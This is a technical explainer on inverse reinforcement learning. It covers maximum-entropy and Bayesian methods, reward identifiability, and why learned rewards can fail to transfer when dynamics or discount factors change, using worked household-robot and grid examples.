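Maximum causal entropy fixes this by averaging over luck before taking the exponential. Each choice can depend only on what has already happened, so the owner compares an expected 6.6 for the rug with 7.29 for the tiles, and crosses the rug on 33% of trips. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets out the equations for the general case, with the entropy weight at 1:

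Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state, and V is a "soft" version of the best available value, which rises when a state offers several good options. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an exact algorithm for the 2008 model learns better rewards than the approximate ones.

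The soft value also distinguishes this model from the Boltzmann rule, which assumes perfect choices from the next step on. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Under the Boltzmann rule, the driver first picks between two equally good roads, so the third route gets 50% of trips and the two that share a road get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third of trips.

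Ziebart and colleagues treat the uneven split as a defect because, in their view, routes with the same reward should be equally likely. This is less clearly right when two routes are nearly the same. If the shared road splits around a traffic island, counting each side as a separate route raises that road's share from a half to two-thirds, though the driver's options have hardly changed. So the choice between the models also depends on how the engineer draws the map.

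### Priors and conventions

*Bayesian IRL*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, keeps every reward that fits and gives each a probability. It usually combines the Boltzmann rule with a *prior*, which states how plausible each reward was before anyone watched the demonstrator:

P(w | trips) ∝ P(trips | w) × P(w)

The learner has to know the dynamics to compute Q for each candidate reward. In exchange, it can report how unsure it is.

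Suppose the only candidates for the driver are (0.5, 0.614) and (1, 2.614), and the engineer considers the first three times as plausible. Both predict the same 80:20 split, so the odds remain three to one after any number of trips. The forecast for the new fast road is 0.75 × 68% + 0.25 × 23%, or about 57%. With equal prior odds it would be 46%. The forecast depends on the prior, as it did on λ in the linear programme, but here the engineer has to state the prior explicitly.

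Economists often choose one reward by convention instead. They fix the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, and measure the others against it. If road B's reward is set to zero, road A's must be 1.386. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this convention to rules that fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Its method first estimates the demonstrator's policy, then solves one linear equation for the only reward that satisfies the rule.

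Such a convention picks out one reward, but not necessarily the true one. The paper proves that, within the maximum-entropy model, the convention doesn't affect comparisons between policies as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. It can affect forecasts once either changes. A reward of 1.386 for "road A" also contains no information about minutes or risk, so it can't be used to score a new road.

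### Continuous motion and unknown dynamics

Researchers often use *inverse optimal control* when the possible movements are continuous, as with a robot arm or a car. As in trajectory optimisation, an engineer chooses the formula for the cost and the method fits its parameters. If the demonstrated movement minimises the cost, small changes to it leave the cost almost unchanged. Setting the slope of the cost to zero at that movement therefore gives equations for the parameters. The engineer also fixes the overall scale of the cost to rule out a cost of zero everywhere.

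For example, suppose a person drives a warehouse cart 10 metres at a steady 2 metres per second, and the cost is θ × (10/v) + v², where the first term penalises time and the second penalises speed. The slope of the cost must be zero at v = 2, so θ = 1.6. One demonstration is enough because the person could have gone slightly faster or slower and didn't.

However, this precision depends on the formula. If the speed penalty is v instead of v², the same demonstration gives θ = 0.4 and the fit is just as perfect. For a 20-metre trip, the cost with v² predicts 2.52 metres per second and the cost with v predicts 2.83. The demonstration determines θ within each formula but not which formula is right, which is a small example of Ravichandar and colleagues' concern about structure.

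Inverse optimal control of this kind needs a model of how the machine moves. *Sampling-based* methods replace the model with trial runs. The obstacle they have to get around is Z, the sum over all possible paths in the maximum-entropy formula. A learner can estimate it from M sampled paths:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(w·fⱼ) / qⱼ

Here fⱼ denotes the feature totals of sampled path j, and qⱼ is the probability that the sampling policy would make the choices in that path. Dividing by qⱼ corrects for the sampling policy making some choices more often than others. The learner does not need the probability that a rug causes a spill, because spills occur in the samples about as often as they do in the environment.

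Arora and Doshi describe *relative-entropy IRL*, which draws the samples from a fixed baseline policy and keeps the learned distribution over paths as close as possible to the baseline's. *Guided cost learning*, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, alternates between adjusting a neural-network cost and training the sampling policy to do well under that cost, so that later samples concentrate on paths with low current cost. Adversarial IRL alternates in a similar way, using a classifier trained to tell the demonstrations from the robot's attempts.

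These methods need a robot or simulator that can make many attempts, and the attempts have to cover the options that matter. Suppose the driver also had a road C, which takes 8 minutes with a risk score of 5, and never used it. With weights of (0.5, 0.614), the driver would take road C on about 16% of trips and would have only a 3% chance of avoiding it 20 times in a row. With (1, 2.614), the driver would almost never take it. Never using road C is therefore good evidence for the second pair of weights, but a learner whose samples never include road C leaves it out of Z and can't use that evidence, so the two pairs remain tied.

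| Method | Assumed form of reward | Assumed behaviour | Required knowledge of dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | A number for each state, or linear in features | Optimal | Transition probabilities, known or estimated |
| Feature matching | Linear in known features | Tries to maximise the reward, perhaps imperfectly | A model or simulator for finding good policies |
| Maximum-margin planning | Linear in known features | Better than alternatives by a margin, with some violations | A known model for each example |
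| Maximum entropy over paths | Linear in known features | Path probability grows exponentially with total reward | A known model, preferably with certain outcomes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Linear, neural network, or one number per state and action with a convention | Maximises reward plus entropy | A known model, or recorded transitions |
| Bayesian IRL | Any form with a stated prior | Usually Boltzmann | A known model for computing Q |
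| Inverse optimal control | A chosen formula with unknown parameters | Minimises the cost, at least locally | A model of the machine's motion |
| Relative-entropy IRL | Linear in known features | Exponential preference over paths, relative to a baseline | Sampled runs from a baseline policy |
| Guided cost learning | Neural network | Exponential preference over paths | Repeated runs on a robot or simulator |

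## Why can a reward that fits one environment perfectly fail in another?

Some parts of a reward may not affect behaviour in the environment where the demonstrator acted, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about them. Those parts can still determine what a robot does in another environment. Researchers call the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour the *feasible reward set*. In 2023, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli analysed how much data a learner needs to estimate this set. More data improves the estimate of the set but doesn't make it smaller.

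Every method that outputs a single reward picks one member of this set, using a margin, a prior or a convention. The choice is harmless if all the members lead to the same behaviour in the new environment. In 2024, Skalse and Abate described exactly how the members can differ and showed that these differences can make transfer fail.

### What unlimited demonstrations leave undecided

*Positive scaling*, such as doubling every reward, leaves the ranking of policies the same in any environment. A learner can detect the scaling only if the demonstrator is noisy and the learner already knows how noisy.

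*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to add hints to a reward without changing the best policy. An engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why the best policy survives, add up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step:

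[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. With finitely many states, the potentials are bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Every path from s₀ therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect the starting state, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

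In the household example, suppose the rug has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. Moving onto the rug adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it one move later subtracts 5, which is also 4.5 after discounting, so the changes cancel and the rug route is still worth 6.6. If the starting table has a potential of 3, both routes lose 3, and the tile route is still better, at 4.29 to 3.6.

The proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so potential shaping is safe under any dynamics. But the terms cancel only if the agent discounts with the same γ that appears in the formula.

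Skalse and Abate call the remaining change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. *Next-state redistribution* moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same:

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a,

where E averages over the next states s′ that the dynamics produce. The rival reward from the household example is a case of this, since it charges the owner's average loss of 2.4 for driving onto the rug whether or not the coffee spills.

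Outcomes that never happen have no weight in the average, so their learned rewards can be anything. Suppose the tiles in the old house never cause a spill. A learned reward of +100 for spilling coffee on the tiles then fits the owner's behaviour perfectly. Now the owner lays the flat mat and also waxes the floor, so that the first tile causes a spill on 2% of trips. Under the learned reward, the tiled route is worth 7.29 + 0.02 × 100 = 9.29, so the robot takes it instead of the mat, which is truly worth 8.6.

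Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other: positive scaling, potential shaping with that environment's discount factor, and next-state redistribution with its dynamics.

A noisy demonstrator's policy leaves much of the reward undetermined. With ten states and four actions, a reward on transitions has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 dimensions, and the policy fixes 30 of them, as in Rawat and Rust's count. Of the other 370, 10 come from potential shaping and 360 from next-state redistribution.

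How much a learner can find out also depends on the demonstrator. In their 2024 article, Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, or one who maximises causal entropy, reveals the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. An optimal demonstrator reveals less. The learner can choose almost any new set of long-run values ψ(s) and build a reward around them, provided that

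E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. This keeps the best actions best, but says nothing about how much worse the others are.

Without the spill penalty, the rug route would be better by 1.71, so an owner who always takes the tiles must put the penalty for a spill above 5.7 (0.3 × 5.7 = 1.71). Penalties of 8 and 80 both fit that behaviour. But on the mat, where spills happen 5% of the time, a penalty of 8 favours the short route and a penalty of 80 favours the tiles. So this learner can fail even if it knows that the owner cares about spills and not about rugs.

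None of this causes trouble in the original environment. If the noisy model is right and the data unlimited, the learned reward ranks every policy there exactly as the true reward does. For an optimal demonstrator, the learned reward at least has the same best policies, as long as the demonstrations include every optimal action. If the owner uses only one of several optimal routes, the learner can't rule out a reward under which a bad route ties with it. Skalse and Abate pointed out in 2023 that these guarantees also cover new starting positions. A robot that learned from trips starting in the living room can start from the bedroom, provided the demonstrator's policy also covers the states in between.

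### When the floor stops being slippery

A reward that fits one environment perfectly can fail when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot that can move up, down, left or right on a square grid. The grid wraps around, so a robot that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite one. The floor is slippery during the demonstrations. If the robot tries to go right, it lands one square to the right, up-right or down-right, each with probability one third. The other directions slip in the same way.

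The plain reward is 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right. The lopsided reward is −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either right-hand diagonal. Both rewards have the opposite signs for the matching squares on the left, and both are 0 for landing directly above or below.

| Action | Plain reward, slippery floor | Lopsided reward, slippery floor | Plain reward, dry floor | Lopsided reward, dry floor |
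|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 | (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Left | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, the two rewards agree about every action, so a demonstrator behaves the same way with either one. Once the floor dries, every move lands where the robot aims, so the plain reward favours going right and the lopsided one favours going left.

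If the plain reward is the true one and the discount factor is 0.9, always going right on the dry floor earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot optimising the lopsided reward always goes left and earns −10, even though that reward fitted the demonstrations perfectly. The robot's suboptimality is 20, the largest possible on this grid, because no policy does worse than −10.

Drying the floor is a big change, but a tiny one can do the same damage. Suppose the probability of going straight rises from one third to 0.34. Take a more extreme lopsided reward, with −199 for landing directly to the right and 101 for each diagonal. On the old floor it still averages (−199 + 101 + 101)/3 = 1. On the new floor it averages

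0.34 × (−199) + 0.66 × 101 = −1,

so the robot turns round and goes left.

The same construction works almost anywhere. It needs only a state and action whose next-state probabilities differ between the old and new environments. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so two different sets can't be multiples of each other. This means some bonus, positive for some next states and negative for others, averages zero under the old probabilities but not under the new ones. Adding any multiple of this bonus to the reward leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. In the new environment, a large enough multiple makes the action the best choice in that state, and a large multiple of the opposite sign makes it a bad one.

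Skalse and Abate's general theorem applies to every behavioural model that next-state redistribution leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones. It shows that if the dynamics change in even one state, the demonstrations no longer guarantee that the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one. A companion theorem uses a scale for how differently two rewards rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite rankings. Whatever the true reward is, the set of rewards that fit the same behaviour has a spread of 1 on this scale in the new environment.

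This surprised the researchers. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate wrote that if a learner's assumed dynamics are slightly wrong, its best policies would "presumably" be similar to the true best policies. The later theorems show that this can't be guaranteed.

The tiny change in the floor reversed a preference worth 1 only with a reward of −199. With the milder values of −1, 2 and 2, going right on the slightly changed floor still averages 0.98. A learner that knows the scale of the demonstrator's preferences and keeps its rewards within modest limits should therefore make only small errors after small changes. The rug example needed no extreme rewards, however, because the chance of a spill fell so far.

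### When the agent becomes more patient

Changing the discount factor causes a similar failure through potential shaping. In Skalse and Abate's three-state example, an agent can go straight to its goal or pass through an intermediate state. Suppose the direct route earns 5 immediately, while the longer route earns nothing on the first step and 10 on the second. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 values the longer route at 9 and takes it.

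Now give the halfway stop a potential x. The first leg earns an extra 0.9x and the second leg earns x less. This works like a loan, with reward paid out early and taken back with interest one move later. At a discount factor of 0.9 the interest is exactly right, and the longer route is still worth 9. If γ₁ is the old discount factor and γ₂ the new one, the longer route's value under γ₂ shifts by

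γ₁x − γ₂x = (γ₁ − γ₂)x.

Suppose the robot uses a discount factor of 0.99 and the learned reward happens to have x = 60. The first leg then earns 54 and the second earns 10 − 60 = −50. The demonstrator still values the longer route at 54 − 45 = 9, but the robot values it at 54 − 49.5 = 4.5, so it takes the direct route for 5. Under the true reward, the longer route would have been worth 9.9 to the robot.

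A smaller change in the discount factor needs a larger potential to reverse the robot's choice. If the new discount factor is 0.901, x = 5,000 lowers the value of the longer route by 5, which is enough. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, can cause such a reversal under any behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged. The only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next, so it never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. In all other environments, the rewards that fit the old behaviour have the largest possible spread after the change, as they do with new dynamics.

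In practice, the robot and the demonstrator can easily differ in patience. An engineer often picks the robot's discount factor for convenience, and nobody knows the demonstrator's exactly. Skalse and Abate note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary fairly widely.

Each kind of move is therefore dangerous for a different reason:

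| Change to the reward that old demonstrations miss | After a change in dynamics only | After a change in discount factor only |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Next-state redistribution | Can change the best policy | Harmless |

If only the dynamics will change, a learner can leave the reward's scaling and potential shaping undecided. Some other differences between rewards are also harmless, as an example from Skalse and Abate shows. In one reward, a particular action earns 1 if the agent stays put and 0.5 if it moves, and every other action earns nothing. A second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Scaling and shaping can't turn one reward into the other, yet the two rank policies identically under every possible dynamics, because both favour taking that action as early and as often as possible. Skalse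 and Abate leave the full list of such harmless differences as an open question.

### Can a better rule for choosing the reward help?

These theorems describe a worst case over all rewards that depend on a state, action and next state. A real learner's choice from that set is biased, perhaps toward small weights, simple formulas or rewards that are mostly zero, and few learners would output −199, 101 and 101. It is reasonable to ask whether we can infer much from the theorems about the rewards that real methods produce.

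Skalse and Abate discuss this objection in an appendix, where they first show that a rule for choosing among the fitting rewards can't restore the guarantee by itself. Suppose two possible true rewards lead to the same demonstrations but need different policies in the new environment. The rule receives the same data in both cases, so it picks the same reward and must be wrong in at least one of them. This applies to the wide margin, the Bayesian prior and the economists' convention.

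Assumptions about the true reward don't help by themselves either, because the theorems show that for every true reward, however ordinary, there is another reward that fits the same behaviour but gives very different results after the move.

To avoid this failure, we can assume both that the true reward belongs to a restricted class and that the learner outputs only rewards from that class. Transfer is then safe if no two rewards in the class agree in the old environment but disagree in the new one.

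One of Skalse and Abate's examples is the class of rewards that are nonzero for only one transition. No two of these differ by potential shaping, so the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. In 2023 they explained this by saying that the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are best, which is true if the outcome of every move is certain but can be false otherwise. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the agent can choose between a sure route of three moves and a one-move short cut that works half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck. The sure route is better with a discount factor of 0.9 (an expected return of 0.81 against 0.5), but the short cut is better with a discount factor of 0.5 (0.5 against 0.25).

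Another example is the class of rewards that depend only on the state and action. Next-state redistribution has nothing to work with here, since such a reward is the same whatever the next state turns out to be. Skalse and Abate say that their theorem about new dynamics then no longer applies, which is correct but less reassuring than it sounds. As they point out later in the same appendix, shaping and redistribution *together* can still turn one reward in this class into another:

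R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The expectation uses the old dynamics, and that is enough to bring the problem back.

In the rug example, we can replace the owner's −8 at the moment of a spill with −8.89 for driving off the rug while there is coffee on the floor. This penalty comes one move later, so it is still worth −8 after discounting. The owner's reward now depends only on states and actions, as does the rival's −2.4 for driving onto the rug, so restricting the class to such rewards rules out neither. The two still agree in the old house and disagree once the mat is down.

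The same formula explains what goes wrong with the logarithm of the policy, the reward that a straightforward version of Fu and colleagues' method recovered. If the demonstrator maximises causal entropy with a weight of 1, the equations for that model give

log P(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

This is potential shaping with the soft value V as the potential, except that it averages over the possible next states instead of using the one the agent reaches. A reward that used the actual next state would be pure shaping and would still work after any change in dynamics. Averaging builds the old dynamics into the reward, so an agent that optimises it in a new environment still acts on the old transition probabilities. The failures in Fu and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary algorithms run into this problem even in cases not constructed to cause it.

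A list of features also restricts the class, and it can remove some of the worst rivals. If spills affect the reward only through a single weight on "coffee spilled", the learner can't give a spill on the rug −8 and a spill on the tiles +100. But if the list also includes "wheels on rug", the class contains that rival reward again.

Simplicity is a more general restriction, and Skalse and Abate sketch how it could guarantee transfer with high probability. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of being simple, by some agreed measure, and the learner always picks a simple reward when one fits. If no two simple rewards agree in the old environment and disagree in the new one, the learned reward transfers with at least 95% probability. They make the same argument for sparse rewards, which are zero nearly everywhere. They leave the details to future work, so it is unclear which measures of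 simplicity would meet the condition in a realistic environment.

The two running examples suggest that preferring simple rewards works better in some cases than in others. It works well on the slippery grid, where 1, 1, 1 is plainly simpler than −1, 2, 2. It works much less well with the rug. A penalty for touching the rug takes one number, just like a penalty for spilling coffee, and the position of a robot's wheels is arguably easier to describe than the state of the floor, so the learner could easily choose the wrong penalty.

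Any restricted class also has to contain the true reward, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* acknowledges that this isn't straightforward to ensure. The same paper suggests that a less demanding way of comparing rewards might allow weaker guarantees, since the present theorems require the learned reward to rank all policies almost correctly, including terrible ones that no robot would adopt. That wouldn't help the robot with the mat, because the policy its learned reward ranks highest is wrong. Separating the two penalties would require a different kind of evidence, such as watching the same owner in a second house where the rug spills less coffee.

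## Under what conditions does a learned reward transfer to new dynamics?

A learned reward can transfer to new dynamics if the learner considers only rewards that depend on the state, or if it observes the same demonstrator in several sufficiently different environments. Both approaches aim to determine the reward up to an added constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, for rewards on states and actions, this is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to a full range of dynamics.

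Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless when every task lasts equally long. But if a task ends on delivery, adding 1 at every step rewards the household robot for delaying.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a policy and a classifier in turn. The classifier, or *discriminator*, estimates the probability that a move came from the expert and not from the robot:

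D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the robot's current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the function the classifier learns. In each round, the robot makes some attempts, the classifier trains on these and the demonstrations, and the policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D). This simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so the robot maximises f plus a bonus for randomness. Training ends when the classifier can do no better than guess. D is then one half everywhere, so exp f equals the expert's probability of taking each action.

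An unrestricted f is therefore the logarithm of the expert's policy, the reward that only restates the old behaviour. Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the engineer keeps g as the reward and discards the potential h. When each action has only one possible outcome, the logarithm of a maximum-entropy policy has exactly this form, with the true reward as g and the long-run value as h. If the true reward also depends only on the state, training to the optimum recovers the reward and the value, each up to a constant.

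This works only if the data can distinguish g from h, so Fu and colleagues require all states to be *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. It always alternates between white and black squares, so no square leads to both colours and the condition fails. A learner could add 1 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1 from every black one, and the total reward of every policy from a given start would change by the same amount. A new robot that can stand still would then have an added incentive to stay on a white square. Letting the first robot stand still during the demonstrations links all the squares and rules this reward out.

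Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 assumes that all states are linked and that the true reward depends only on the state. Under these assumptions, any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all dynamics. Theorem 5.2 is the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must be state-only. The converse depends on the assumption that the true reward is state-only, because a true reward that also depended on actions would still transfer perfectly to new dynamics.

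The proof of Theorem 5.1 has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Neither reward depends on the action, so E[Φ(s′)] must be the same for every action. If outcomes are certain, Φ must then be equal at all the states that s leads to, and the links extend this equality to the whole environment. But Φ need not be equal at those states when outcomes are random, because only its averages have to match.

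The theorem can then fail, as it does in an environment that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use for another purpose. The environment has two states, and every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. The states are linked, but the choice of action doesn't affect the next state, so the expert chooses at random under any state-only reward. Rewards of −1 and +1 for state 1 therefore explain this behaviour equally well.

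The rug example has the same problem. Let the owner's reward be −8.89 for being on the rug just after a spill, and the rival's be −2.67 for being on the rug at all. Both now depend only on the state. If the robot always leaves the rug on its next move, the two rewards still agree in the old house but disagree about the mat.

In a random environment, a state-only learner can therefore find the true reward only if the actions differ enough in where they lead. Fu and colleagues tested environments with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. Requiring E[Φ(s′)] to be equal across four actions gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials, so we would expect a state-only learner to find the true reward. It did, and its reward produced optimal behaviour under a new set of transitions. A learner whose reward could depend on both state and action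 did only slightly better under the new transitions than acting at random.

### How well does the state-only restriction work?

Fu and colleagues also tested transfer in two simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. In the first, a point moved through a small maze to a goal, and they changed which side of the wall was open. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the new maze. A copied policy scored −29.9, and an older adversarial method that evaluates whole paths scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

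In the second task, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and the researchers then shrink and disable two of its front legs.

| What the new ant uses | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the older method | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

The ant with the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The copied policy failed to move forwards at all. This is a success for reward learning, but the ant scored only about 41% of what it did when trained on the true reward. Restricting the reward also isn't enough by itself. The older method learned poorly even in the original task, so it had little to transfer.

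Restricting the reward to states to make it more transferable can also reduce performance in the original environment when actions matter. For example, a reward that depends only on position can't express the owner's dislike of hard braking. Fu and colleagues compared state-only and state-action rewards on ordinary imitation tasks, with no change in dynamics. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored 891.9, about half the state-action version's 1839.8, while the expert scored 1811.2. The loss was much smaller for a simulated swimmer, where the state-only version scored 136.4 and the state-action version scored 139.1.

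Several later studies got poor transfer from adversarial IRL. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) argues that the state-only approach is sound and that the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it often causes the poor transfer. The paper replaces the linking condition with a condition on the matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. In the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, P − I must have rank one less than the number of states. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others.

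An engineer rarely knows P, so Zhang and colleagues treat each of its rows as random and use random matrix theory to show that large environments almost always meet the condition. However, under this assumption, a robot can jump from any state to any other with broadly similar probability, unlike in a maze or a house. Zhang and colleagues allow for obstacles, but only a few relative to the size of the environment. The condition also averages over the expert's actions, so an environment can meet it even if different actions lead to the same places. The two-state environment meets the condition, with a rank of 1, even though its demonstrations give no information about the reward.

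Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They transferred rewards between mazes, and from an ordinary ant robot to ones with disabled or lengthened legs. They learned the reward using proximal policy optimisation, which trains only on attempts by the current policy, then trained a policy for the new maze or robot using soft actor-critic, which reuses old attempts. This combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned using soft actor-critic transferred poorly. Unstable training therefore probably caused some of the earlier failures, so those failures are weak evidence about whether state-only rewards can transfer.

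### Why a second environment helps

Watching the same owner in a second house can separate the two rewards that the first house could not. Suppose the learner knows that a delivery is worth 10 and how noisy the owner's choices are. Let c be the penalty for driving onto the rug and p the penalty for a spill. In the first house, the owner takes the short route on 33% of trips, which implies an average penalty of 2.4. In the second house, where the flat mat causes a spill only 5% of the time, the owner takes it on 79% of trips, which implies a penalty of 0.4. This gives two equations:

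c + 0.3p = 2.4

c + 0.05p = 0.4

Subtracting one from the other gives p = 8 and c = 0, which are the owner's true weights. The rival reward predicted 33% in both houses.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed in 2016 that a learner should choose the environments in which it watches the demonstrator. Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh extended the idea to a series of tasks in 2017. They showed that a learner who chooses the tasks, and sees the demonstrator's full policy in each, can identify the reward. They also bounded the number of mistakes a learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks.

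For noisy experts, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, and Paul Rolland and colleagues gave an exact test for this in 2022. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, each environment leaves 10 of the state-action reward's 40 dimensions undetermined. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain, combining the two environments leaves undetermined only the changes to the reward that neither can determine alone. Two 10-dimensional sets in 40 dimensions generally overlap only where they must, which here is the constant, since no environment determines it.

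Rolland and colleagues' test is a rank condition:

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

P⁰ and P¹ are the transition probability tables for the two environments, with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state. E is a table of the same shape, with a 1 where the column matches the row's state and a 0 elsewhere. The columns of E − γP⁰ span the reward changes that can't be detected in the first environment, and the columns of E − γP¹ span those that can't be detected in the second. Placing these two tables side by side gives 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. Adding the same constant to every reward can't be detected in either environment, and this overlap lowers the rank by one. A rank of 2|S| − 1 therefore means that no other kind of reward change goes undetected in both.

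This test assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, the learner can still learn almost nothing from two environments that pass. Suppose the two houses have spill probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29. The equations still have one solution, but the learner must divide by the difference between the probabilities, 0.01. If the estimated penalties are off by 0.05 in opposite directions, p is off by 10, so the learner could even conclude that the owner likes spills. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, the same errors change p by only 0.4.

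Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. They treat each environment's undetectable changes as a flat surface in the space of all rewards and measure the *principal angles* between the two surfaces. The smallest angle is always zero because both surfaces contain the constant. The next smallest, θ₂, shows how well the environments separate everything else. If the experts in both environments come within ε̂ of the best achievable value under the learned reward, the suboptimality in *any* new environment is at most

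ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the environments, the possible rewards and the expert's randomness. Reducing θ₂ from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger.

The theory was tested in a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. Rewards were learned from two experts, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, then tested in a south wind, or with no wind and rearranged controls. With stronger winds, the two training environments differed more and the learned rewards transferred better.

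The numerical guarantee is much weaker than this experiment suggests. One factor in the bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, when the discount factor is 0.9, the entropy bonus is the usual one, and the largest reward equals the weight on the bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The theorem is more useful for choosing environments than for predicting how much reward a robot will lose.

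The proof also assumes that the expert takes every available action with some positive probability. Suppose instead that the owner always takes the tiles in the first house and always crosses the mat in the second. These choices rule out the rival reward, but c = 1 and p = 5 fit them as well as the true c = 0 and p = 8. In a third house with a 20% chance of a spill, the tiles are worth 7.29 under both rewards. The short route is worth 7.4 under the true reward but only 7 under the alternative, so the alternative wrongly favours the tiles.

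A single environment can be enough if the new one is similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the possible rewards are bounded, the loss stays small as long as the *largest* principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. The bound on rewards excludes extreme values such as the −199 in the slippery-floor example.

### Choosing where to watch

Changing an environment is often easier than getting another demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's weight or friction in minutes but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore developed a method that chooses which dynamics the expert should act in next.

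Their method starts with a warm-up, in which the expert acts under each available set of dynamics in turn. The learner fits a single reward to all the demonstrations, then estimates how much the expert's behaviour under each set of dynamics would change if the reward changed slightly in various directions. The learner requests a new demonstration under dynamics where behaviour would change a lot in a direction for which the learner has little data. It then updates the reward and repeats.

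Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many sets of dynamics are available, though the length of the warm-up does. If only one set is informative, collecting demonstrations from each set in turn wastes most of them on the others.

For dynamics outside the available set, the bound has a second term, a *bias* that more demonstrations can't reduce. It covers any part of the reward that affects behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training environments. For example, if none of the training houses has stairs, no number of demonstrations by the owner will reveal how bad it is to drop a cup down the stairs. Reducing the bias requires a more varied set of training houses.

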